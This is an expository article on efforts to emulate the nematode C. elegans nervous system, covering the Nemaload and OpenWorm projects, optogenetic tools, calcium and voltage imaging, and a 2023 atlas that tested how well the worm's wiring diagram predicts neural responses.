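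Dalrymple expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. When a reader asked for something more exact, he gave 76 percent confidence that a "complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist on 8 June 2014, and 99.8 percent that one would exist on 1 January 2020.

Together they imply a third probability. If the first date passed without success, the chance of success by the second should be

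(99.8 − 76) / (100 − 76) ≈ 99 percent

So by Dalrymple's numbers, the project would almost certainly meet its second deadline even if it missed its first. A reader similarly objected that 0.2 percent was too low even for the chance that a catastrophe would disrupt civilisation in the next eight years. Dalrymple answered by splitting the 0.2 percent into 0.04 percent for any event that would disrupt neuroscience, including the collapse of civilisation, and 0.16 percent for the possibility that emulating the worm was hard enough to take eight years.

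Dalrymple accepted that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but said that knowing about it did not make it go away. One reader suggested correcting for it by taking 10 to 15 percentage points off technological forecasts. Another reader ignored the technical argument and argued that PhD students usually start out far too optimistic and graduate after five or six years with something nowhere near their original goal. This reader gave a 90 percent probability that there would be no whole-brain emulation of the worm by 2015.

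Nobody settled what "complete" and "functional" meant. The reader who had asked for the forecasts worried about borderline cases, such as a simulation that seemed complete except for one missing pattern of activity. Dalrymple replied that turning even a fairly clear goal into an objective test generally took months, and that for his own purposes a result that satisfied him was enough. The reader registered both forecasts on PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions, and the 2011 discussion links to both entries, although *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a LessWrong review, reports that nobody recorded them.

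### Nemaload

Dalrymple called the project Nemaload. He planned to engineer worms whose neurons would give off light when active and would also respond to light, and to build an automated device that would run the following loop:

1. Activate a chosen neuron with a focused laser.
2. Record how the other neurons respond.
3. Use the responses to update a statistical model of the whole network.
4. Let the model choose the next neuron to activate, and repeat.

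This would provide the evidence of signs and strengths that earlier modellers lacked. For the final test, Dalrymple wanted to upload worms that had learned different behaviours and check that the simulations reproduced those behaviours, which is essentially the test Kaufman proposed in 2014. In the discussion of *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (2012), which Dalrymple posted as davidad, a reader pointed out that a working worm simulation could also help set an upper limit on the computing power that whole-brain emulation needs.

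Dalrymple never built the automated device, the 2021 review's author told a reader. He left the project in 2012, a year after making the forecasts. Kaufman noted in the discussion of *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* that the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, received updates until April 2014. Dalrymple also contributed to a 2013 paper on neural recording methods, but Kaufman found that it mostly discussed what was possible in theory and drew little on Nemaload experiments.

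The project ended partly for lack of money. Dalrymple later said that he received on the order of $10,000 from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The whole project would have cost about $1 million, and Thiel lost interest before it was finished. Dalrymple wrote that he would not have had to cancel the project when he did if he had had $1 million at the start.

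In 2021, Dalrymple said he had been overconfident about how easy the work would be, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it. He thought very little work towards a worm-uploading machine took place from 2014 to 2017. Occasionally, an undergraduate summer intern at the MIT laboratory of Edward Boyden, a pioneer of optogenetics, would look into it for a month. Dalrymple guessed that these internships made up 3 to 8 percent of the total effort worldwide.

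He could not say for certain why no one in the laboratory took the project on full time, but he thought it was a poor choice for an academic career in three ways:

- It required advances in several fields at once, including worm genetics, optics, computer vision and automated experimental design. An academic usually does best by advancing one specialism.
- Even complete success would mainly have shown that neural activity somehow encodes learned behaviour, which most scientists already believe. Partial success would have been worth less still. Biologists interested in one circuit could study it more cheaply by making only a few neurons fluoresce.
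- The worm is a long way from human medicine, which motivates most funding for the life sciences. Many of Nemaload's technical solutions would not carry over to animals with skulls and billions of neurons.

This account comes from someone whose own forecast had failed, and it attributes much of the failure to circumstances. But it explains how a project could stall even though no one had shown its method to be wrong. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) puts more emphasis on the tools. It argues that in 2013 the necessary methods either did not exist or were not ready for practical use, and that faster microscopes and brighter calcium indicators arrived over the next few years. If so, $1 million might have kept Nemaload going, but the project probably would still have missed its 2014 date.

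### OpenWorm

OpenWorm took nearly the opposite approach. Its founders started building the simulation with the data they had and planned to fill in the missing values later. According to Asterisk, the project began on 1 January 2010, when an engineer, Giovanni Idili, announced on Twitter a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, saw the message and was presenting the idea at conferences by August. By early 2011 the two had put together a team. The group was decentralised, published its code and data openly, and aimed to model the complete animal.

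Some neuroscientists thought it was too early to start. Kenneth Hayworth, who worked on brain scanning, told Kaufman that David Hall, who had helped collect data on the worm's wiring, advised against spending time simulating the worm from the existing data. Hall's reason was that so little was known about how its neurons and synapses worked. Hayworth thought a well-studied piece of a mammal's nervous system, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate despite its larger size. Researchers already had good models of what the retina does, and they could often tell from a cell's appearance whether its synapses were excitatory.

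Larson disagreed, and *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* quotes both sides. Larson pointed out that the retina had no connectome in 2011 and that biologists still disagreed about its cell types, whereas every worm neuron had a name. It was also much easier to alter genes and image activity in worms. Larson called the signs of the synapses "known unknowns", for which modellers could use provisional values in a simulation until someone measured the real ones. Building the framework first would show which measurements were missing, and biologists could then coordinate their work to collect them.

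This is a good argument for building a framework, but it depends on someone then making the measurements. OpenWorm relied mostly on data from dead worms and had no laboratory programme like Nemaload's to supply the rest. Larson complained that government agencies had very little interest in funding methods that could identify which of the worm's synapses are excitatory and which are inhibitory.

The team's first product, in 2011, was a structural model of all 302 neurons, written in NeuroML, a standard computer language for describing neurons. It showed the cells' shapes, and the team planned to add the connections and whatever electrical data they could find. This work led to c302, a program that turns the wiring diagram into a network a computer can run. Users choose the level of detail, from simple integrate-and-fire neurons to cells with ion channels and graded synapses. Most of the electrical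 values are assumptions, so c302 is better understood as a tool for producing many possible worm models than as one finished model.

The body model is called Sibernetic. In 2011 Andrey Palyanov, a member of the group in Russia, was replacing an earlier rigid worm with a soft one. Sibernetic represents the worm's elastic body, its muscles and the surrounding liquid as many small particles that push and pull on their neighbours. The program calculates the forces on each particle, moves it slightly and repeats. Larson described the body as a "read out" for the nervous system, because if the simulated neurons behaved correctly, the body should crawl or swim like a real worm.

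When the developers joined the two programs, signals ran only from the neural model to the body model. The neural model calculated how strongly each muscle should contract, and the body model contracted it. The bending of the body and contact with the surroundings had no effect on the neurons. A one-way model has to produce the wave of bending from the neurons alone, so it cannot test Niebur and Erdős's idea that feedback from the body drives the wave. A later model, BAAIWorm, sent information about the surroundings back to the neurons.

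OpenWorm's developers also wrote validation tests, which compare parts of the model with measurements from real worms. At the smallest scale, a test might compare the current through one type of ion channel with published recordings. At the largest, it compares the simulated worm's movement with that of filmed worms. These tests can catch mistakes, but they couldn't check the strengths of individual synapses, because nobody had measured those across the worm. Matching the worm's movement wouldn't show that the synapses were right either, since very different synapses can produce similar output, as the lobster models showed.

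In 2013 the project held its first conference, in Paris, and The Atlantic ran an article on whether the virtual worm was the first sign of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes explosive. Larson was more modest in a 2015 CNN interview, quoted in *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, where he said the project had come "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. The quotation includes no scale for the percentage and no completion date, so it is more a rough judgement of progress than a forecast.

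Progress after that was slow, and observers disagree about why. According to Asterisk, OpenWorm did not get much closer to a scientific whole-brain simulation over the following decade because the data were not available. In the comments on the 2021 review, one reader thought the project had taken on too much by trying to be a general platform for biology. Another blamed its small budget and contrasted it with the Human Brain Project, a European programme that received about €1 billion in 2013. More money or a narrower goal would have helped with the software, but measuring the missing synaptic strengths would still have required experiments on living worms.

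### The Lego robot

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, who had worked with OpenWorm, connected a program based on the worm's wiring diagram to a wheeled Lego robot. A sonar sensor replaced the worm's sense of touch at the nose. When the robot came close to an obstacle, the program activated the corresponding sensory neurons, and the activity spread through the mapped connections. The program added up the signals reaching the muscles on each side and used the totals to drive the left and right wheels. The robot could move forward, stop at a wall and back away. The news site Science Alert reported that scientists had uploaded a worm.

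Kaufman wrote *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* in response. As far as Kaufman could tell, Busbice had set every connection to either +1 or −1, so all excitatory connections had the same strength, as did all inhibitory ones. It was unclear how Busbice had chosen the signs, but Kaufman's best guess was that they came from the Hiroshima model of 2005. If so, some of the robot's wormlike behaviour might have come from that model's search for wormlike behaviour.

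The model neurons were also simple threshold units, which poorly match the worm's graded voltages. A commenter on Kaufman's post thought Busbice was lucky that the robot did anything sensible, and compared its behaviour to that of a Braitenberg vehicle, an imaginary robot whose sensors connect almost directly to its wheels. Such a vehicle can avoid walls with two sensors and two wires, so avoiding walls is very weak evidence that a network works like a worm's nervous system, even when its connections come from a map of the real one.

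Even with realistic neurons, the robot would not have been an upload, because its weights were fixed and did not come from a particular worm. Kaufman thought worm simulation had changed little since 2011 and that the outlook for human emulation had worsened substantially, because improvements in computing seemed to be slowing.

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory later extended Busbice's approach. They used integrate-and-fire neurons and made each weight proportional to the number of synapses between two cells, so connections differed in strength. Their simulated worm also turned back when it bumped into a wall. A commenter on the 2021 review, who called the Lego robot "very much overhyped", described the laboratory's model as a small step forward and believed it was a summer intern project with little funding.

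## Reading and writing neural activity with light

Electrodes can activate and record only a few worm neurons at a time, and the experimenter must first hold the animal still and cut through its tough outer layer. The worm is transparent, so light can reach its neurons without any cutting. To use light this way, biologists genetically engineer the neurons to make two kinds of protein. Actuators change a neuron's activity when light strikes them ("writing"), and indicators change brightness when the neuron's activity changes ("reading").

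### Switching neurons on

The best-known actuator is channelrhodopsin-2, a protein from a single-celled green alga. It sits in the cell membrane and holds a molecule of retinal, a relative of vitamin A. It works in four steps:

1. The retinal absorbs blue light and changes shape.
2. The protein around it shifts, which opens a pore through the membrane.
3. Positive ions, including sodium and calcium, flow into the cell and raise its voltage.
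4. When the light goes off, the pore closes and the voltage drifts back to rest.

*An economical and highly adaptable optogenetics system for individual and population-level manipulation* describes a low-cost set-up for worms and reports that light of 440 to 460 nanometres works best.

In the equation for a worm neuron, channelrhodopsin adds one more current, −L(V − E), where L grows with the brightness of the light and E is close to 0 millivolts. A cell that rests at −60 and has a leak of strength G then settles at

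V = −60G / (G + L)

If L equals G, the voltage rises to −30. Doubling L raises it only to −20, so the effect levels off. L also depends on how much channelrhodopsin the cell has made, which varies between cells and animals. So an experimenter who knows the brightness of the light still doesn't know exactly how strongly it drives the neuron, which matters when measuring the strength of a synapse.

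Channelrhodopsin does not work in worms without retinal, so experimenters mix retinal into the bacteria that the worms eat. Worms raised without this supplement serve as a control. They carry the same added gene but should not respond to the light, so if they do, something other than channelrhodopsin is responsible.

The review *Nociception and pain* credits Georg Nagel and colleagues with the first use of this method in a multicellular organism, the worm. In 2005 they put channelrhodopsin-2 into the worm's muscles, and blue light made the muscles contract. When they put it into the touch neurons, light made the worms back away as if touched, even in mutants that lacked the channel these neurons normally need to detect touch. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a different 2005 paper, by Boyden and colleagues, for the first use in the worm, but that paper concerned rat neurons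 in a dish.

Worms avoid blue light, and it affects their neurons directly, so researchers often use mutants that lack LITE-1, one of the worm's own light-sensing proteins. They can also use an actuator that responds to longer wavelengths. *Application of the red-shifted channel rhodopsin Chrimson* describes worms with Chrimson, a red-sensitive channel that others had already used in flies and mice. *Bimodal Activation of Different Neuron Classes* (Erbguth, Prigge and colleagues, 2012) introduced a green-sensitive channel to the worm, so that experimenters could drive two classes of neuron separately with two colours.

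Other variants are mutated so that the channel closes very slowly. Schultheis, Liewald and colleagues (2011), in *Optogenetic Long-Term Manipulation of Behavior and Animal Development*, used such channels to keep neurons and muscles active for minutes with a one-second pulse of light, and for days with repeated dim pulses. These channels are useful for studying development but too slow for measuring how quickly a signal passes from one neuron to the next.

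### Switching neurons off

Some actuators silence a neuron by lowering its voltage. Halorhodopsin uses the energy of light to pump chloride, a negative ion, into the cell, and archaerhodopsin uses it to pump positive ions out. Each pump moves only about one ion per photon it absorbs, so keeping the neuron silent requires continuous bright light.

A light-gated chloride channel lets many ions through for each photon, but it works differently. It pulls the voltage towards a fixed value, much as an inhibitory synapse does. Suppose a cell rests at −60, and an excitatory synapse as strong as the leak has raised it to −30. A chloride channel four times as strong as the leak, with a target of −80, would bring it to

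V = (−60 + 0 + 4 × (−80)) / (1 + 1 + 4) ≈ −63

The cell is then almost back at rest, although the synapse is still active. If activating a neuron with light makes the worm turn, that neuron can cause turning. Silencing the neuron with light shows whether the worm also needs it to turn, at least under the conditions of the experiment.

### Choosing the cell

Most experiments select cells genetically. Every gene has a promoter, a stretch of DNA that determines which cells the gene is active in. Biologists attach the channelrhodopsin gene to the promoter of a gene that is active in the neurons they want. But few promoters are active in just one neuron.

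*Specific Expression of Channelrhodopsin-2 in Single Neurons of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Schmitt, Schultheis and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that uses two promoters that are both active only in the target neuron or pair of neurons. One promoter makes its cells produce an enzyme that cuts DNA at marked sites. The other drives the channelrhodopsin gene, but a piece of DNA blocks the gene until the enzyme cuts that piece out. Only a neuron in which both promoters are active makes channelrhodopsin, so the experimenter can illuminate the whole worm and activate just that neuron or pair. The method requires knowing accurately where each promoter is active and making a new strain of worm for every target.

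The alternative is to put the actuator in many neurons and aim the light. A projector can light one part of a crawling worm if a camera and a computer track the animal. Schmitt and colleagues called this technically demanding. An ordinary beam also hits every cell above and below the target.

Two-photon excitation confines the effect in depth. The laser emits photons with about half the energy that the actuator needs, so a molecule responds only if it absorbs two of them almost simultaneously. The rate of such events grows with the square of the light's intensity. Take a beam of power P that covers an area A in some plane of the tissue, so that its intensity there is P/A. The total excitation in that plane is

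- ordinary light: A × (P/A) = P
- two-photon light: A × (P/A)² = P²/A

With ordinary light, the total excitation is the same in every plane the beam crosses. With two-photon light, it is greatest at the focus, where the beam's cross-sectional area is smallest. In a plane where the beam is ten times as wide, the area is a hundred times as large and the total excitation is a hundredth of that at the focus. Two-photon light can therefore pick out one neuron in a strain whose neurons all contain the actuator, which is far more practical than breeding 300 strains, one for each neuron.

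### Calcium indicators

When a neuron's voltage rises, channels in its membrane open and calcium enters. GCaMP indicators detect this calcium. They combine a green fluorescent protein with calmodulin and a short peptide. When calmodulin binds calcium, it wraps around the peptide, and this change of shape makes the fluorescent protein brighter. A microscope shines blue light on the neuron and measures the green light the indicator emits.

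The signal lags because calcium has to enter the cell and bind to the indicator, and it fades slowly because the cell then has to remove the calcium. *Transsynaptic viral tools in neural circuit analysis*, a 2026 review, puts the delay after a neuron fires at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The brightness then takes a fraction of a second or longer to fade. If it falls by half every 0.5 seconds and two spikes occur 20 milliseconds apart, the signal from the first has faded by less than 3 percent when the second arrives, and the recording shows a single bump almost twice as tall as one spike would produce. *Decoding Neuronal Ensembles from Spatially-Referenced Calcium Traces* (2025) describes this blending as a continuing difficulty for software that tries to recover the spikes.

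Missing spikes are less of a problem in the worm, where most neurons rely on graded potentials, but inhibition is harder to deal with. A quiet neuron contains little free calcium, so its brightness may barely change when another neuron inhibits it. A modeller could therefore mistake an inhibitory synapse for no synapse unless the receiving neuron was already active.

For brain-wide recordings, biologists usually add a tag that sends the indicator to the cell's nucleus. The neurons in the worm's head are so close together, and their fibres so tangled, that an indicator spread throughout the cells would appear as a green blur. Nuclei appear as separate round spots that software can find. However, a nuclear indicator misses calcium signals confined to a neuron's fibres, where most of the worm's synapses are.

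### Voltage indicators

A voltage indicator sits in the membrane and changes brightness when the voltage across the membrane changes. It can follow the voltage within milliseconds and show falls as well as rises. For the worm, it measures the quantity V in the modellers' equation.

The first genetically encoded voltage indicator, FlaSh, joined a fluorescent protein to a potassium channel that changes shape with voltage. Its brightness changed by at most 5.1 percent, and it was too slow to follow spikes, according to *Fluorescent sensors for intracellular signaling in the brain*, a 2025 review. The review counts more than 30 voltage indicators since FlaSh. Some also join a voltage-sensing protein to a fluorescent one, some use a light-sensitive protein related to channelrhodopsin, and others combine a protein with a synthetic dye.

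Their signal is still weak, for several reasons that compound one another. A calcium indicator can fill the cell or its nucleus, but a voltage indicator works only in the thin membrane, so fewer molecules contribute. Fast recording also leaves little time to collect light. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons fluctuates by about √N, or a fraction 1/√N of the total. For a 5 percent change to stand out at three times this noise,

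0.05 = 3/√N, so N = 3,600 photons per neuron in every frame.

If the light stays the same, a camera that takes 200 frames a second collects less than a hundredth as many photons per frame as one that takes 1.7, so the relative noise is about 11 times greater. Noise is a bigger problem with small neurons, such as those of zebrafish and the even smaller ones of worms. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (2026) estimates that zebrafish neurons, about 5 micrometres across, need two to four times as much light as mammalian neurons twice as wide.

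In the worm, researchers have therefore used voltage indicators on individual neurons rather than whole brains. In 2024 Tokunaga and colleagues recorded from single neurons in several hundred worms, for 30 to 60 seconds each at 20 to 250 frames a second, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Progress has been faster in fish. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (2026) reports recording about a quarter of the brain's neurons 200 times a second.

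Two recent advances from work on other cells could also help in the worm. Most indicators show that the voltage has changed but not its value in millivolts, because their brightness also depends on how much indicator the cell has made. *Absolute Membrane Potential Recording with ASAP-Type Genetically Encoded Voltage Indicators* (Nair, Rodewald and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how long the indicator takes to emit light after absorbing it, which depends far less on the amount of indicator and so can give the absolute voltage. *A red-emitting, genetically encoded indicator for two-photon voltage recording in vivo* (Yang, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) introduced an indicator that glows red, leaving more of the spectrum free for an actuator. The limited spectrum is a serious constraint when one neuron has to contain both.

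### Reading and writing in the same worm

Channelrhodopsin-2 and GCaMP both respond to blue light, so the light used to record a neuron also activates it, an effect called crosstalk. In *Activity of the C. elegans egg-laying behavior circuit*, a single light both excited the indicator and opened the channelrhodopsin. Crosstalk is acceptable when the aim is to activate a whole class of cells and watch the result, but it prevents an experimenter from recording undisturbed activity and then activating one chosen neuron.

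Red-sensitive actuators do not solve the problem, because they also respond to shorter wavelengths. At 488 nanometres, the wavelength usually used to image GCaMP, Chrimson produces about 35 percent of its maximum current. Some worm researchers worked around this by using only the first few seconds of each recording, since the actuator takes effect faster than the calcium signal.

Sharma, Randi and colleagues (2024), in *TWISP*, looked for a better combination of indicator and actuator. They first tried red calcium indicators, which were too dim for their 20-millisecond exposures. They then kept the green indicator GCaMP6s, moved the imaging light to 505 nanometres, and searched for an actuator that responds only to bluer light. To test each candidate, they put it in every neuron, lit the worms with two colours at equal intensity, and scored whether they paused, reversed or coiled up.

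| Actuator in all neurons | Light at 475 nm | Light at 505 nm, for imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Channelrhodopsin-2 | Worms respond | Worms respond |
| Chrimson | Worms respond | Worms respond |
| TsChR, a bluer channelrhodopsin | Worms respond | Little or no response |
| GUR-3 with PRDX-2 | Worms respond | Little or no response |

They chose GUR-3 paired with PRDX-2. GUR-3 is a worm protein related to taste receptors, and PRDX-2 is a protein that makes GUR-3's response to light more reliable. Biologists do not know exactly how the pair works. PRDX-2 may detect reactive oxygen molecules that light produces inside the cell and then activate GUR-3, or GUR-3 may itself be a light-gated channel. Either way, light on the cell body is enough to activate the neuron, so a two-photon spot doesn't have to match the shape of the neuron's membrane.

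Putting an actuator in every neuron was toxic. High doses of the added DNA killed the worms, and larvae that made a lot of TsChR never reached adulthood. Sharma and colleagues suspected that most of the damage occurred early in development, so they made the actuator genes' expression depend on the drug dexamethasone. The worms develop without the drug, then receive it for about 20 hours before young adulthood.

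The resulting strain is called TWISP, for "transgenic worm for interrogating signal propagation". Sharma and colleagues film calcium throughout the head, and in some animals the tail, with 505-nanometre light. Every 30 or 60 seconds, an 850-nanometre two-photon laser activates one neuron for half a second. In one recording, they activated the neuron AIYL, and both AIM neurons responded strongly. The wiring diagram shows no direct synapse from AIY to AIM, so this response would have been hard to predict from the diagram alone. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, a later paper from the same laboratory, uses TWISP to survey such responses across the head.

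This is close to the loop Dalrymple planned for Nemaload, except that it does not choose the next neuron automatically. It has three weaknesses as a source of data for a model. First, the worms are unhealthy. They carry around 50 added pieces of DNA and are shorter, slower and less fertile than normal worms, though they still respond well to a gentle touch. Most of this harm seems to come from the indicator and the colour labels rather than the actuator. Second, the worms are immobilised on a stiff gel with a paralysing drug, and *A modular multi-color fluorescence microscope for simultaneous tracking of cellular activity* (2026) notes that immobilisation alters neural activity. Third, the method is slow. At one neuron every 30 seconds, activating each of 150 head neurons once would take 75 minutes.

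### From one neuron to most of the head

Biologists first recorded activity across the worm's brain in 2013, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*. A microscope recorded about 100 neurons while the worm lay immobilised in a small channel. In 2014, Akst's *Neurons in Action*, a news article in The Scientist, reported that researchers had imaged all 302 neurons at once. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives much lower coverage. Both could be right if the 2014 microscope captured light from the whole animal without separating every neuron from its neighbours.

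A microscope usually records a whole brain as a stack of thin slices. A spinning-disk confocal microscope scans each slice through a rotating disk of pinholes, which block light from other depths. The rest of the tissue still receives light and bleaches without contributing to the picture. A light-sheet microscope illuminates only the slice it is recording, so it wastes less light and can record faster.

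Imaging speed matters because the worm's head can swing more than 100 micrometres in under a second, according to Columbia University's Hillman Lab page *C. elegans*. The head could move about 60 micrometres between volumes at 1.7 volumes a second, many times the width of a neuron, but only about 4 micrometres at 25 volumes a second. The lab's SCAPE microscope, a light-sheet instrument, has recorded the whole body in two colours at more than 25 volumes a second. *Microfluidics-Enabled Simultaneous Imaging of Neural Activity and Behavior*, from 2025, describes another approach, in which a device holds only the head still and lets the tail move while a light-sheet microscope records the brain at 20 volumes a second.

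Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded worms that could crawl freely. Their neurons contained a calcium indicator and a red protein whose brightness does not depend on activity. The procedure had these steps:

1. A near-infrared camera films the body. A neural network finds the head in each picture, and a motor moves the microscope stage to keep it centred.
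2. A spinning-disk microscope records the head in green and red.
3. Software finds the neurons in the red images, where they are visible whether active or not.
4. To match neurons over time, the software pairs each volume with about ten others in which the worm had a similar posture. It rotates, stretches and then bends one volume until it fits the other, and groups the spots that repeatedly coincide.
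5. It divides each neuron's green signal by its red signal. Movement tends to affect both colours equally, so this removes much of its effect.
6. It corrects for the gradual loss of brightness as the fluorescent proteins bleach.

A mistake in the fourth step would join signals from different neurons into one false record. Atanas and colleagues tested for this with a strain in which only some neurons contained a green protein of constant brightness. If the software confused two neurons, the green signal should jump. They estimated from the number of jumps that the software followed the right neuron in 99.7 percent of frames.

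### Naming the neurons

A recording is of limited use to a modeller until each spot is matched to a named neuron, because only then can the modeller compare it with the wiring diagram or with other worms. A neuron's position helps but isn't enough to identify it reliably. In NeuroPAL, a strain that Yemini and colleagues published in 2021, neurons can also be identified by colour. They make different combinations of four fluorescent proteins, and a given neuron has the same colours in every worm. *Toward a more accurate 3D atlas of C. elegans neurons* contrasts this with Brainbow, an earlier technique that can separate neighbouring cells but colours neurons at random, so the colours differ in every animal.

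Researchers name the neurons after the main recording. Atanas and colleagues immobilised each worm, photographed the colours one at a time with different lasers, and compared the combined picture with a reference guide. They then matched the picture to the earlier recording of the moving worm. They did this for 40 worms, leaving some neurons unnamed because the colours were too dim or two candidates looked alike. The work is slow and needs expertise, and *Unifying community-wide whole-brain imaging datasets enables robust automated neuron identification* calls it a bottleneck for the field. Software now does some of it. *Deep neural networks to register and annotate cells*, published in 2026, describes AutoCellLabeler, a program that names more than 100 classes of neuron in the head.

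### What the recordings of moving worms showed

Atanas and colleagues recorded more than 60 worms for about 1,000 minutes in total. The 14 animals in the main set each explored a surface with a little food for 16 minutes, while the microscope recorded 1.7 volumes a second. It captured an average of 143 ± 12 head neurons per animal.

To describe what each neuron's activity had to do with behaviour, they fitted an equation that can be written as

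n(t) = b + [r(t)(αv(t) + βh(t) + γp(t)) + s(n(t−1) − b)] / (s + 1)

Here n is the neuron's predicted activity and b is its baseline. The worm's velocity is v, the bend of its head is h, and the rate at which it pumps food is p. The weights α, β and γ set how strongly the neuron's activity reflects each of these. The factor r has one value when the worm moves forward and another when it moves backward, so a neuron can, for example, reflect head bending only during forward movement. The number s sets how long past movements continue to influence the neuron's activity. If s is 10, the influence of a movement falls by half in about seven frames, or 4 seconds.

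On average, 83 of the 143 neurons reflected at least one of the three behaviours. When Atanas and colleagues paired one worm's neural activity with another worm's behaviour, fewer than 3 percent of the neurons appeared to reflect that behaviour, so the equation was probably not so flexible that it could fit any data. Some neurons reflected what the worm was doing at that moment, and others reflected its velocity averaged over about half a minute. About 30 percent of the neurons changed what they reflected when the worm's state changed.

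Modellers can test their models against these findings. For example, a model of the worm whose neurons respond only to the present moment is incomplete. But the equation predicts neural activity from behaviour, while an emulation has to predict behaviour from neural activity. As Atanas and colleagues pointed out, the equation also cannot show whether a neuron causes a movement or only receives signals about it. Finding out requires interfering with the neuron. *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026) does this for worms that navigate by smell, combining brain-wide recording with interference in specific cells. During turns, the neurons became active in a consistent order.

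### Coverage, speed and duration in 2026

Brain-wide recordings of freely moving worms have changed little since 2023. *Whole-brain calcium imaging in freely-moving C. elegans during aversive copper boundary encounters* (2026) contains recordings of 27 worms, made in 2023 and 2024 with the same method. Each recording lasts 16 minutes and captures about 1.67 volumes a second, and the example in the documentation has 139 neurons. The best recordings that track neurons separately and simultaneously still cover about half of the nervous system. Faster microscopes record calcium at 20 to 25 volumes a second, and voltage recordings of single neurons reach 250 frames a second. Researchers can repeat sessions of 5 to 15 minutes over several days, for a total of a few hours in a worm's life of about two weeks.

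No experiment combines the best of these figures, mainly because they all draw on the same supply of light. A fluorescent molecule emits only a limited number of photons before it bleaches. If bleaching were the only limit, and each frame needed the same number of photons from a neuron, the total number of frames would be fixed. A recording that lasts 16 minutes at 1.7 frames a second would then last about 8 seconds at 200 frames a second. Brighter indicators and light-sheet microscopes reduce this trade-off but don't remove it. Even at 1.7 frames a second, Atanas and colleagues had to discard a few recordings because of severe bleaching.

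Stronger illumination doesn't solve this problem. It bleaches the indicator sooner and produces reactive molecules that damage cells, and blue light changes the worm's behaviour. Scattering blurs neurons deep in the tissue. This is a milder problem in the worm, which is 50 micrometres thick, than in a fly, where air-filled tubes in the brain scatter light strongly. The longer wavelengths of two-photon lasers scatter less, but such a laser usually scans one point at a time, so Sharma and colleagues used one to activate single neurons and ordinary light to film the rest.

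## What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out: measurements from 2019 to 2026

In 2021 NeuroPAL let biologists match recordings to the wiring diagram and check whether neurons with many synapses between them are active together. Eviatar Yemini's group found no correlation between wiring and activity, and an independent team found the same a year later, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025).

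Recordings of spontaneous activity are a weak test of the wiring diagram. They don't reveal a strong synapse if the sending neuron stays inactive, and two unconnected neurons can be active together because a third drives both. A better test is to activate one neuron and see which others respond.

### Activating the head neurons one at a time

Francesco Randi, Anuj Sharma, Sophie Dvali and Andrew Leifer of Princeton University activated neurons one at a time across the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded. Their *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) combines data from 113 worms of the TWISP strain, whose neurons contain both a calcium indicator and a light-sensitive actuator. They immobilised each worm and filmed it for up to 40 minutes, at two volumes a second. Every 30 seconds, software located the neurons in the latest volume, picked one more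 or less at random, and pointed a two-photon laser at it. When they aimed the laser 4 micrometres too high or too low, the neuron did not respond, so the laser could activate a neuron without affecting most of its neighbours.

They kept a trial only if the target neuron brightened. Each such trial tested the target's effect on every other neuron that they could follow and name. They measured 23,433 pairs, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head, counting A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A. They measured each pair between 1 and 59 times. The pairs include 186 of the 188 head neurons, though not all 186 were targets. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), which reuses the data, counts 168 neurons that the laser activated.

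A neuron's brightness also changes without stimulation. To identify genuine responses, Randi and colleagues compared the size and shape of each signal with signals from control recordings in which no neuron was stimulated. With so many pairs, the usual 5 percent threshold would produce more than 1,100 false positives even if no neuron ever responded. They therefore used a stricter measure, the q value, which limits the share of false positives among the pairs that pass. They called a pair "functionally connected" if q was below 0.05.

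Of the 23,433 pairs, 1,310 (about 6 percent) passed. Up to about 65 of these could be false positives. A separate test identified "functionally non-connected" pairs, in which any response was too small to matter. Many pairs passed neither test, including some that seemed to show clear responses in individual trials. The 6 percent is therefore a lower bound on the share of pairs that can influence each other.

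About 11 percent of the functional connections were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because calcium indicators can show inhibition only in a neuron that is already active.

Two neurons can be functionally connected without sharing a synapse. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, activating A may produce a response in C, and the atlas then lists A and C as connected. The shortest route through the wiring diagram between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

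### How well the wiring predicted the responses

In some cases the response matched what anatomy and genetics suggested. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine and has synapses on OLL, which makes a chloride channel that acetylcholine opens, so SAAD should inhibit OLL. When Randi and colleagues activated SAAD on one side of the head, OLL's activity fell. More generally, neurons wired directly to the activated neuron were more likely to respond than neurons further away in the wiring. Yet a large fraction of directly wired pairs turned out to have no functional connection.

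A synapse count covers only the direct route between two neurons, so Randi and colleagues also tested the wiring with a model that includes every route. Its equations are much like the earlier one for a worm neuron. They made the strength of each connection proportional to its average number of synapses across four connectomes, and inferred its sign from the transmitter and receptor genes that the two cells express. They followed other worm models for the remaining values. They then injected current into each model neuron in turn and calculated the peak response of the others.

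Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured responses. To score the agreement over all pairs, they used

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the same average response for every pair, which ignores the wiring, scores 0. The model scored below 0, so its predictions were worse than this baseline.

That result could mean that the wiring is misleading or only that the guessed strengths and signs were wrong. Randi and colleagues therefore made a second version, fitting the strengths and signs to the measured responses but still using only the connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor. Some of the error may come from assumptions in both versions about the neurons' speed and how synapses respond to voltage.

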